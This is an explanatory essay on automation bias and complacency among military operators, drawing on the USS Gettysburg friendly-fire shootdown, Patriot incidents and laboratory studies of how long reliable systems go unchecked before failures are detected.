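# Automation Bias in Military Operators and the Delayed Detection of System Failures

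## What is automation bias, and what counts as a delayed detection?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, instead of seeking and weighing other information. It can arise wherever a person supervises a machine that does part of the job, such as an air-defence system that sorts aircraft into friend and enemy, an autopilot, or a program that recommends targets. When such a machine has worked well for a long time, people tend to check it less. If it then starts to fail, the detection delay is the time that passes before the people responsible recognise the failure.

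In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile brought down a jet after its two crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane length or two behind its target. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jet they hit for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at the ships. The cruiser's Identification Friend or Foe system (IFF), which tracks friendly aircraft automatically, was malfunctioning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over in the combat information centre and did not know about the fault, so the returning jets looked to them like unknown contacts. "Multiple data points" should have indicated that the aircraft were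 friendly.

An attack on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, or fratricide in US military reports. This one happened because the crew misclassified a detected object, meaning they assigned it to the wrong category.

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not use the term "automation bias". It blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. The full investigation comes closer. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes its reference to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the data network that connects ships and jets, were working properly. These explanations are compatible. The watch relied too heavily on its screens, and poor training and cohesion help explain why nobody corrected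 this in time.

### Bias, complacency and the errors they produce

The phrase "more than its accuracy warrants" is the hard part of the definition to apply. Suppose a system classifies aircraft correctly 99 times in 100 and the operator has nothing else to go on. An operator who follows it in the hundredth case is unlucky rather than biased. To show bias, an investigator needs to know the ground truth (what was actually the case) and what else the operator could have known at the time. The Gettysburg investigators applied a test of this kind when they judged the captain's decision against "the totality of information available" to him and found it wrong. The test is easy to misuse in hindsight, when the one signal that mattered stands out from all the others. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the Army's Patriot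 air and missile defence system and others like it, thought that an Army board had misused hindsight in this way against a Patriot officer in 2003. Operators should have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley adds that crews have to build this trust through experience, because a system may be reliable against one kind of target but not another.

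Automation complacency, by contrast, means checking an automated system less than the task requires, usually because it has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention. An operator who stops looking at the radar picture behind the label "hostile" is complacent, while one who looks, sees something that does not fit and follows the label anyway shows automation bias. Writers often conflate the two. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, treats reduced vigilance as one of the effects of bias. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a complacent operator needs a reason to look at the other evidence, while a biased one needs a reason to believe it.

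Hawley describes how the Army's pride in Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War led to complacency, and then to unwarranted reliance on the system's automatic mode. In the Gettysburg case, by contrast, IFF and Link 16 had been giving trouble for weeks. The crew's trust rested on a mistaken belief about that recent record, which nobody had corrected for the new shift.

Both conditions lead to errors of omission and commission. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. On the Gettysburg, IFF did not mark the jets as friendly, and the watch did not act on the other signs that they were. The launch itself was an action, however, and real accidents seldom fit neatly into one category. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues classify Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire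 incidents as commission errors.

A more recent possible commission error occurred in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that a US intelligence report had stated that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI and had misidentified the cargo. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the incident would appear to be a textbook example of automation bias.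 That is plausible but goes slightly beyond the known facts, since Keating also acknowledges that CNN's account does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. Without knowing what other information the analyst had, one cannot say whether it contradicted the AI.

Keating also uses the term for a pattern in which automation reduces total errors while the share due to humans rises. This second meaning is best avoided because the pattern can occur without any bias or change in human behavior. If machine errors fall from 90 to 10 and human errors stay at 10, the human share rises from 10% to 50%.

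### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Overreliance is one of several problems that can arise between people and automation. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley proposed a scheme for classifying these problems that the field still uses. They defined *use* as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, which depends on trust, workload and risk, and varies so much from person to person that it is hard to predict. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or decision biases. These correspond closely to complacency and automation bias.

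*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. It commonly results from false alarms, which often happen because the designers ignored how rare the real event is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of hostile aircraft and goes off wrongly for only 1% of harmless ones, and one aircraft in a thousand is hostile. Among 100,000 aircraft, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 hostile ones but also goes off for 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The crew hears about ten false alarms for every real one and may well start to ignore the alarm, even though its makers can truthfully describe it as 99% accurate.

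Algorithm aversion, a narrower idea than disuse, means rejecting correct advice from an automated system in favour of one's own judgment. In air defence, it can do as much harm as over-reliance. Hawley gives the example of a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together and operators who distrust the automation and hold it back could be overwhelmed. Both errors can occur in the same kind of organisation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that human operators often under-use automated aids and also often rely on them too much. Simply teaching operators to be suspicious of automation can therefore replace over-reliance with under-use.

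*Abuse*, the last term in the scheme, occurs when designers automate functions, or managers introduce that automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks were not automated. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may stem from design decisions made years earlier.

Patriot's automatic mode fits the description fairly well. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to intercept a salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace where misclassification is considerably more likely. It received the automatic mode partly because Safeguard's was available, and the mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

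### Who is in control

How much a slow operator matters depends on how the work is divided. Hawley distinguishes these arrangements:

- Manual control: people perform most or all of the task.
- In-the-loop control: people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions.
- Supervisory control, or on-the-loop control: the system runs every part of the operation automatically, while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when necessary.
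- Autonomy: the system runs without human guidance, and nobody is able to intervene.

Patriot can operate under either in-the-loop or supervisory control. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who is slow to examine a friendly aircraft's track therefore does the aircraft no harm in semi-automatic mode, although the same delay would let a real missile get closer. In automatic mode, the delay results in a launch against the friendly aircraft.

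In supervisory control, the operator also relies on a computer for information about the process instead of observing it directly. A fault in the machine can therefore corrupt the evidence the operator needs to detect that fault, as happened on the Gettysburg.

The official label can also mislead. A decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options such as targets and leaves the decision to a person, is officially in-the-loop, but the person has very little control if they approve whatever appears. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas targets. Hawley had reached the same conclusion about Patriot long before, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

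### The four moments of a detection delay

"They noticed too late" can describe several different failings. Marking four moments and finding the longest gap between them helps distinguish these failings.

| Moment | What happens | USS Gettysburg, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The failure begins | IFF and Link 16 give recurrent trouble for weeks |
| 2 | Evidence of it becomes visible | IFF data are stale or missing; the returning jets appear as "unknown" |
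| 3 | Someone notices | At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time the strike group's legal officer sees friendly tracks where there had seemed to be a missile |
| 4 | Someone acts | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire for almost five minutes |

The detection delay runs from moment 1 to moment 3. Between moments 1 and 2 the fault is hidden, and even a perfectly attentive operator cannot find it without a deliberate test. Complacency and bias act between moments 2 and 3, when the evidence is available but people miss it or explain it away. The gap between moments 3 and 4 is a delay in responding, which needs separate treatment because it has different causes: unclear authority, bad communications, and disbelief. On the Gettysburg, this delay hardly affected the outcome because both missiles had left the ship by 11:26.

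The table also doesn't show that the delay depends on which failure it is measured from. Both the identification equipment and the classification of particular jets failed on the Gettysburg. The delay is minutes at most if measured from the misclassification, but weeks if measured from the equipment failure. People did notice the equipment problem during those weeks. Several watchstanders later described the intermittent IFF faults to investigators, but TWZ reports that word of them did not properly travel up the chain of command. By the definition used here, a failure remains undetected until the people responsible recognise it, so a technician's private knowledge does not end the delay.

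The shortest delays involve one operator and last seconds or minutes. On 5 December 2001 an American controller north of Kandahar changed the battery of his GPS device during a bombing run. According to Time's *The Curse of ‘Friendly Fire’*, he did not realise that the restarted device was now giving his own position as the target, and a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound bomb there. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002), summarising a Washington Post report, said that three American soldiers and five Afghans died. Hamid Karzai, soon to lead the country, was among the injured.

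A crew's delay in detecting a failure can last hours. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, Link 16 was down from about six o'clock until just after nine, more than two hours before the launch. The crew had time to ask what else on the display might be unreliable, but because of the shift change, the people who needed to ask had not heard about the IFF fault.

An organisation can take years to detect a problem. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper setting out the risks of running air defence automatically. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and an Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The soldiers at the consoles had no control over that eleven-year delay.

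Counting cases sometimes measures the delay better than timing it. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters while managers trusted the software's figures over substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. Counting cases also suits laboratory experiments, where the experimenter can decide in advance which case will be the first failure, meaning the first error an operator meets after the system has performed correctly for a long time.

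### Old automation and new AI

The evidence on these delays comes from three kinds of automated system. Air defence systems include Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, the combat system aboard the Gettysburg. Flight automation includes autopilots and other systems that manage an airliner's path. The newest group uses machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. It includes Lavender, the Maven Smart System that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon for command and control, and the AI tools analysts now use to write intelligence reports.

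Patriot in 2003 was an older, rule-based kind of automation, whose engagement logic was written by engineers and not learned from data. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Patriot may still hold lessons for AI in 2026. Hawley argued in 2017, with self-driving cars in mind, that even with better technology someone still has to do the hard part, which is to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, understand the system well enough to doubt it, and step in quickly. Kahn and colleagues reason similarly when they use the Army's handling of Patriot and the Navy's handling of Aegis as lessons for organisations that adopt AI.

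The argument applies to the human half of the problem but not to the machine half, because two shootdowns by a rule-based system do not show how often, or in what ways, a machine-learning system will err. Time pressure is one similarity. Patriot crews had very little time to check a track when facing ballistic missiles, and critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 feared similar pressure in AI targeting, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The systems may differ in how much of the evidence operators can see. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its sources.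 If she is right, more of the delay will fall between the first two moments, where closer attention to the screen does not help.

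## Why does a long run of good performance weaken monitoring?

Even when the evidence of a failure is on the display, someone has to look at it. Looking takes effort, and an operator who checks a reliable machine nearly always finds that it was right. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe what follows as a feedback loop:

1. The machine gives correct advice, and the operator's trust in it rises.
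2. The operator puts less effort into checking and turns to other work.
3. Nothing bad happens, because the machine is usually right.
4. The operator learns that skipping a check is safe, and skips more of them.

The more reliable the machine, the longer trust keeps rising and checking keeps falling without interruption. A failure that the operator notices sets off the opposite loop, in which trust falls and checking increases. The Berlin psychologists expected failures to have a much stronger effect than successes, but the operator of a very reliable machine seldom experiences a failure.

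Checking also brings very little reward when a machine rarely errs. If it errs once in 1,000 cases and each check takes 30 seconds, an operator who checks every case spends more than eight hours per error found. This helps explain why people check less, whether or not doing so is rational.

In this account, trust changes first and attention follows. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, instead treat attention as central. In their model, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, in which automation draws attention away from the underlying evidence. How much attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the machine.

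Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, gave a simple formula for where an operator's eyes go:

P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Four factors affect how often an operator looks at a display: salience (how eye-catching it is), the effort of moving the eyes to it, expectancy (how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there), and value (the importance of the task it serves). A long run of correct performance lowers expectancy and can leave the other three unchanged. An air-defence operator may therefore believe that the raw radar picture is vital and still rarely look at it. Wickens similarly notes that people rarely look at seldom-changing displays at the edge of the workspace, even when they value them.

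Operators' stated trust is also a poor guide to their behavior. According to slides from the US National Academies, people's trust in automation correlates positively, but often weakly, with how much they depend on it. A commander would learn more about whether a crew is checking its system by watching the crew than by asking how confident it is.

### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges.

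*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments, with 24 adults. In every ten-minute block, a pointer on one of the gauges drifted off centre 16 times. Usually the automation caught the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

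The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants. For half of them it caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25%). For everyone else, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants to focus on steering and fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

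After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability detected more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose automation had constant reliability. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later block, and in the 1993 paper the gap becomes substantial after about 20 minutes. Both groups had been good at spotting faults by hand during training, so the constant group was not simply worse at the task. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

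Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose system missed 7 faults in 16 monitored it about as badly as people whose system missed 2, so high trust in an excellent machine cannot explain the result. Parasuraman's team drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that a person forms on first meeting it and that repetition strengthens. Consistent behavior reinforces this view even if the system is mediocre, whereas changing behavior does not. However, the comparison between the two levels is weak evidence. If the groups were equal in size, there were only six people at each level, and a real difference could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

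The other experiment in the 1993 paper removed the steering and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to monitor, participants detected failures very efficiently, and constant or variable reliability no longer made a difference. Complacency in this simulation therefore required other tasks competing for attention. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, cites a 1996 analysis of 143 real incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that fits this finding. Failure to monitor was the most common error of awareness, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation.

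Some of the attention that automation frees moves to other tasks, but some seems to be lost to the job entirely. In the 24-person experiment, the complacent participants, who caught fewer gauge faults, steered and managed fuel no better than those who caught more. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in simulated air traffic control. Automation reduced participants' workload, but they did no better on their remaining tasks and reported feeling more disengaged.

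### Do rarer failures make things worse?

Even the better system in the 24-person experiment missed a fault every five minutes on average, and a participant using it experienced 20 misses before the experimenters switched it off. No military would knowingly field air-defence equipment that unreliable, so the results may be a poor guide to how people monitor a machine that errs once a month. However, frequent failures may have kept the participants more alert than the crew of a reliable system would be, in which case the experiment would understate the problem. The 1992 report raised the possibility that complacency would also limit performance when reliability was between 99% and 100%, but its experiment did not test this.

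Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies for *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several automated displays for failures, and the researchers also tested whether they would detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, which also got worse as participants gained experience with the system and was poorest where the display required the most thought. In the dissertation that reports this work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) adds that participants who had more trust and confidence in automation, and those who used it more often, monitored worse overall.

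In these studies, higher reliability made monitoring worse, which answers the objection fairly directly and contradicts the earlier finding that the level of reliability does not matter. Bailey and Scerbo's finding is the more relevant of the two for military systems because they tested the range of reliability in which such systems are supposed to operate. Trust rose and monitoring worsened as reliability increased, but neither study shows that trust was the cause, because reliability could have affected each separately.

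Bowden's experiment isolated the effect of expectation. The automation failed only once, by missing a conflict between aircraft. The researchers used instructions to change how reliable participants expected it to be at that moment, while its actual record stayed the same. Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability, which supports the expectancy term in Wickens's formula. Trust still rose with time on the task before the failure, so experience mattered as well.

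*System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* used a hospital simulation to compare systems of low and high reliability with one that issued only a single incorrect alert, which no participant rejected.

Experiments with a single failure have their own weaknesses, and they establish the direction of the effect much better than its size. Each participant provides only one hit or miss, so estimates are rough unless the sample is large. A participant who misses the failure may not have been checking, or may have checked without knowing what a failure would look like, having never seen one. These experiments also still last only a few hours, while the process they study takes months or years in a real control room.

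### Looking without seeing

An operator who misses a fault may still have looked at the relevant readings. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could tell whether participants had looked because the software logged every check. In the study, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault set off the alarm, a computer aid diagnosed it. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds.

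One group of 14 had an aid that only diagnosed faults. Another group's aid also listed the necessary actions, and a third group's aid carried them out once the participant confirmed. The remaining 14 students worked without an aid. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. On the earlier faults, the aid had raised accuracy to about 100%, compared with about 91% for students working alone. Both results matter when deciding whether to field such a system.

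According to the log, over two hours of work with the aid, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the essential ones on average. They cut mainly the laborious checks, which makes the change look less like sensible economy. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart. The students who left out these interventions were mostly users of the most automated aid.

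But incomplete checking accounted for only 7 of the 18 errors. The other 11 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it, whether or not they had opened everything, spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

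Another experiment tested the idea with 88 students, stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, although they had just opened a reading that showed it was much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

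The numbers are very small, and the questionnaire cannot fully distinguish students who failed to take in a reading from those who misremembered it a moment later. Still, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. Pilots have shown the effect too. In a 2007 simulator study cited by Manzey's team, pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight system's mode and still made errors about which mode it was in.

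This complicates the distinction between complacency and automation bias. An operator who opens the sensor feed without absorbing what it shows looks diligent but is inattentive, as a complacent operator is. In a military system, a log entry showing that an analyst opened the source imagery before approving a target would therefore prove only that the image was on the screen. Requiring analysts to open the imagery would not prevent this kind of error.

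### The first failure

The 88-student experiment also tested the feedback loops. All the students used the most automated aid, and the researchers split them into four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the researchers used to test everyone.

| Had the aid failed at the start? | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Accepted it after 20 correct ones |
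|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students seeing their first failure, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen one. A single early failure also sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after their trust had recovered, students who had seen the early failure still opened 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. This supports training with deliberate failures, although Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

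This experiment gave less support to the loop that is supposed to weaken monitoring. Students without an early failure trusted the aid more as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they did not check significantly less from one half-hour to the next. The difference in errors between runs of 5 and 20 correct diagnoses was not significant, and students meeting their first failure made fewer errors after the longer run. Perhaps the students had already formed their view of the aid in training, when it was always right, or perhaps two hours was too short. Bailey and Scerbo did find that monitoring declined with experience, so the claim that longer runs do more harm has support, but less than the claim that the first failure is especially dangerous.

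Noticing a failure doesn't always change behaviour. Gawron describes computer experiments that Victor Riley ran in 1996, in which undergraduates could choose whether to let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers. The proportion using the automation did not fall after it failed.

Wickens argues that people handle the first failure worst because it is totally unexpected. He reports a study in which 48 people with air traffic control experience worked through several blocks with an aid that resolved every conflict correctly, until its advice directed one aircraft into the path of another. Participants' success at keeping aircraft apart dropped sharply on that first failure, but much less if they had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes.

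How the machine fails also matters. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave participants in a process control simulation several trials with a perfect diagnostic aid. On the next trial, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Participants without advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Missing advice gives users a reason to look for themselves, which an air-defence crew lacks when a radar track carries a confident but wrong label. Misclassification is therefore more dangerous than a blank screen, provided the crew has time to work without the aid.

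People also differ in how susceptible they are, since most of the 88 students caught the error. Researchers have tried to measure this difference with a questionnaire on "complacency potential". In a 2001 NASA study that Gawron summarises, 40 undergraduates took the questionnaire and completed two 40-minute sessions of monitoring, fuel management and manual tracking. Those with high scores were worse at monitoring the automation, but they were also worse at manual tracking, and their scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a measure of everyday absent-mindedness. The questionnaire may therefore measure general inattention as much as any specific complacency about automation, and it would be an unreliable basis for choosing crews.

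### Vigilance, awareness and skill

The vigilance decrement, a decline in people's ability to notice changes as a watch goes on, also makes failures harder to catch. It does not require trust in a machine, and a lookout watching an empty sea can suffer from it. It probably did not cause the 1993 results, because participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently. But those gauges went wrong every minute or so, and the sessions lasted half an hour. An air-defence crew may wait weeks for anything unusual, so the participants' performance is little evidence that the crew would stay alert.

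Operators can also lose situation awareness, which is knowledge of the events that matter to their task. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the concept, divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Automation can weaken understanding even in someone who keeps watching, because people remember their own actions better than those they watch a machine take, and many systems do not display what they are doing or why. An operator may therefore notice that something is wrong but still need time to work out what.

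Wickens argues that this problem gets worse as machines take over more of the job. In one experiment, participants moved a simulated robotic arm along a guidance line, either by hand or with an autopilot. The autopilot group did better as long as the system worked. On the seventh trial, after several hours of perfect automation, the line led towards a table. The autopilot group now did worse, while the bad guidance only slightly hurt the performance of those steering by hand. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found the same general pattern, with more automation improving routine performance but worsening performance after a failure. Situation awareness also declined, but that effect was weak, and Wickens warns that the correlation does not prove that lost awareness caused the poor responses.

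The life-support experiment with 56 students does not fully fit the pattern. The most automated aid produced no more commission errors than the others. Of the 14 students who used it, 5 accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 and 7 of 14 for the less automated aids. With groups that small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The degree of automation may also matter more when a person has to take over a moving machine than when they have to reject a diagnosis.

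Loss of manual skill affects what happens after someone has noticed the failure. In the final block of the same experiment, all the students worked without an aid. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or listed actions kept the capsule's oxygen within range considerably better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse than before. This second group's ability to control the system by hand had declined, but their ability to diagnose faults had not. Short spells of automation don't seem to reduce manual skill. In 1992, Parasuraman's team found no lasting harm when people returned to manual control after ten minutes. Manzey and colleagues suspect that their own experiment underestimates the loss among operators who have used automation for years.

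## How long can a fault stay hidden when a reliable system is rarely checked?

In 2000 the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that people who miss a machine's failures in an experiment have not necessarily checked too little. Anyone with several displays to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time, so a brief fault can come and go unseen even if the operator divides their attention perfectly. Before calling the miss complacency, a researcher needs to know how often the operator should have looked. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the pair's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. If so, any job that depends on it will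 produce some misses, whoever does it.

### When is it right to check less?

A simple cost-benefit rule shows why less checking can be the right choice. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals the error, L the loss that catching it prevents, and c the cost of the check. As a machine becomes more reliable, p falls and fewer checks are worth their cost. For the machine described earlier, which errs once in 1,000 cases, a 30-second check that reveals 80% of errors pays only when an error would cost more than about ten hours' work. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is far worse than that, so almost any check the crew has time for is justified. But under missile attack, 30 seconds spent on one track may let a missile through elsewhere. A crew could then be right to skip the check and still shoot down a friend.

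Moray's test compares operators' actual checking rate with the optimal rate. Operators who check less than the optimum are complacent, those who check more are sceptical, and those who match it are "eutectic", his word for well-balanced. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied this test to the flight simulation from the 1993 complacency experiment. In their earlier repeat of that experiment, with 24 people and an eye tracker, the group whose automation caught a constant 87.5% of faults was the worst at spotting the rest and looked at the gauges significantly less than the others. The group with a constant 56.25% did better, a difference the original experiment had not found.

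To find the optimum, the researchers asked people to look at one display at a fixed rate, paced by a metronome, and measured how performance depended on that rate. They then calculated which division of attention gave the best overall result, weighting the three tasks equally. The best division was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. This division was almost the same at both levels of reliability.

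By this standard, the people with the more reliable system checked too little. Their checking became less efficient over the first three ten-minute blocks but then improved, and by the eighth it was comparable to the other participants'. Complacency should grow with experience of a reliable machine, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that it did not explain the poor monitoring. They suggested that too little reward for looking was part of the reason. For the same effort, a participant who caught every failure in a block would find seven with the less reliable system but only two with the more reliable one. The gauge also reset itself after ten seconds, and no one told participants about the failures they had missed.

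This reply to the complacency account is only partly convincing. The group did check too rarely for much of the session, and it still detected failures poorly once its members were checking often enough, which may be another case of looking without seeing. The best checking rate also depends on a judgement about how much each missed failure matters. The model applies the same penalty for missing every failure in a block whether there were two or seven, so each miss counts three and a half times as much with the more reliable system. If every missed failure counted equally, the best checking rate would be somewhat lower for that system, as Moray and Inagaki's argument implies.

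Diagnosis experiments offer a clearer benchmark because the researchers know which readings are needed to verify each diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without fully checking it. This is direct evidence of under-checking when measured against complete verification, though complete verification may not be worth the effort in every job.

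*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, compared people's use of automated aids with a statistical ideal. The aids were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Participants did better with the 85% and 96% aids than with the 60% aid, but they came closest to the ideal with less reliable aids, because even an ideal user gains little from a poor aid. Falling short of the ideal does not prove over-reliance, since people can also fall short by ignoring a good aid.

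A correctly calculated checking rate can become wrong when the machine's error rate changes. If an uncaught error is 50 times as bad as the burden of making a check, and a check catches 80% of errors, then checking is worthwhile when the machine errs in 5% of cases but not when it errs in 1%. An operator who has sensibly stopped checking has also lost the easiest way to find out that the error rate has changed.

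### What does a clean record prove?

An operator usually judges the error rate from the machine's record. Suppose its true error rate is p and each case is independent. The chance of n cases in a row without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

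The result is a 95% upper bound on the error rate, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because no patient has yet come to harm. They took it from a 1983 paper called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?*

After 300 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. The approximation behind these figures is too rough for short records, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 28% after nine clean cases and 95% after one.

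People do draw conclusions from a single case. In May 2015, a team of railway workers near Doncaster, England, walked back from a job along a line that was open to trains. Nothing happened, so they assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch, and they had a near miss. They all agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor, according to the accident investigators' account quoted by Aerossurance.

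Longer runs without an incident can also mislead. Urs Gruber, of the Swiss avalanche research institute in Davos, gives the example of a slope where each descent has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering an avalanche. That is far above the accepted risk, yet 19 descents in a row still have a 38% chance of passing without incident. A skier who reaches the bottom safely does not learn how close the snow came to giving way.

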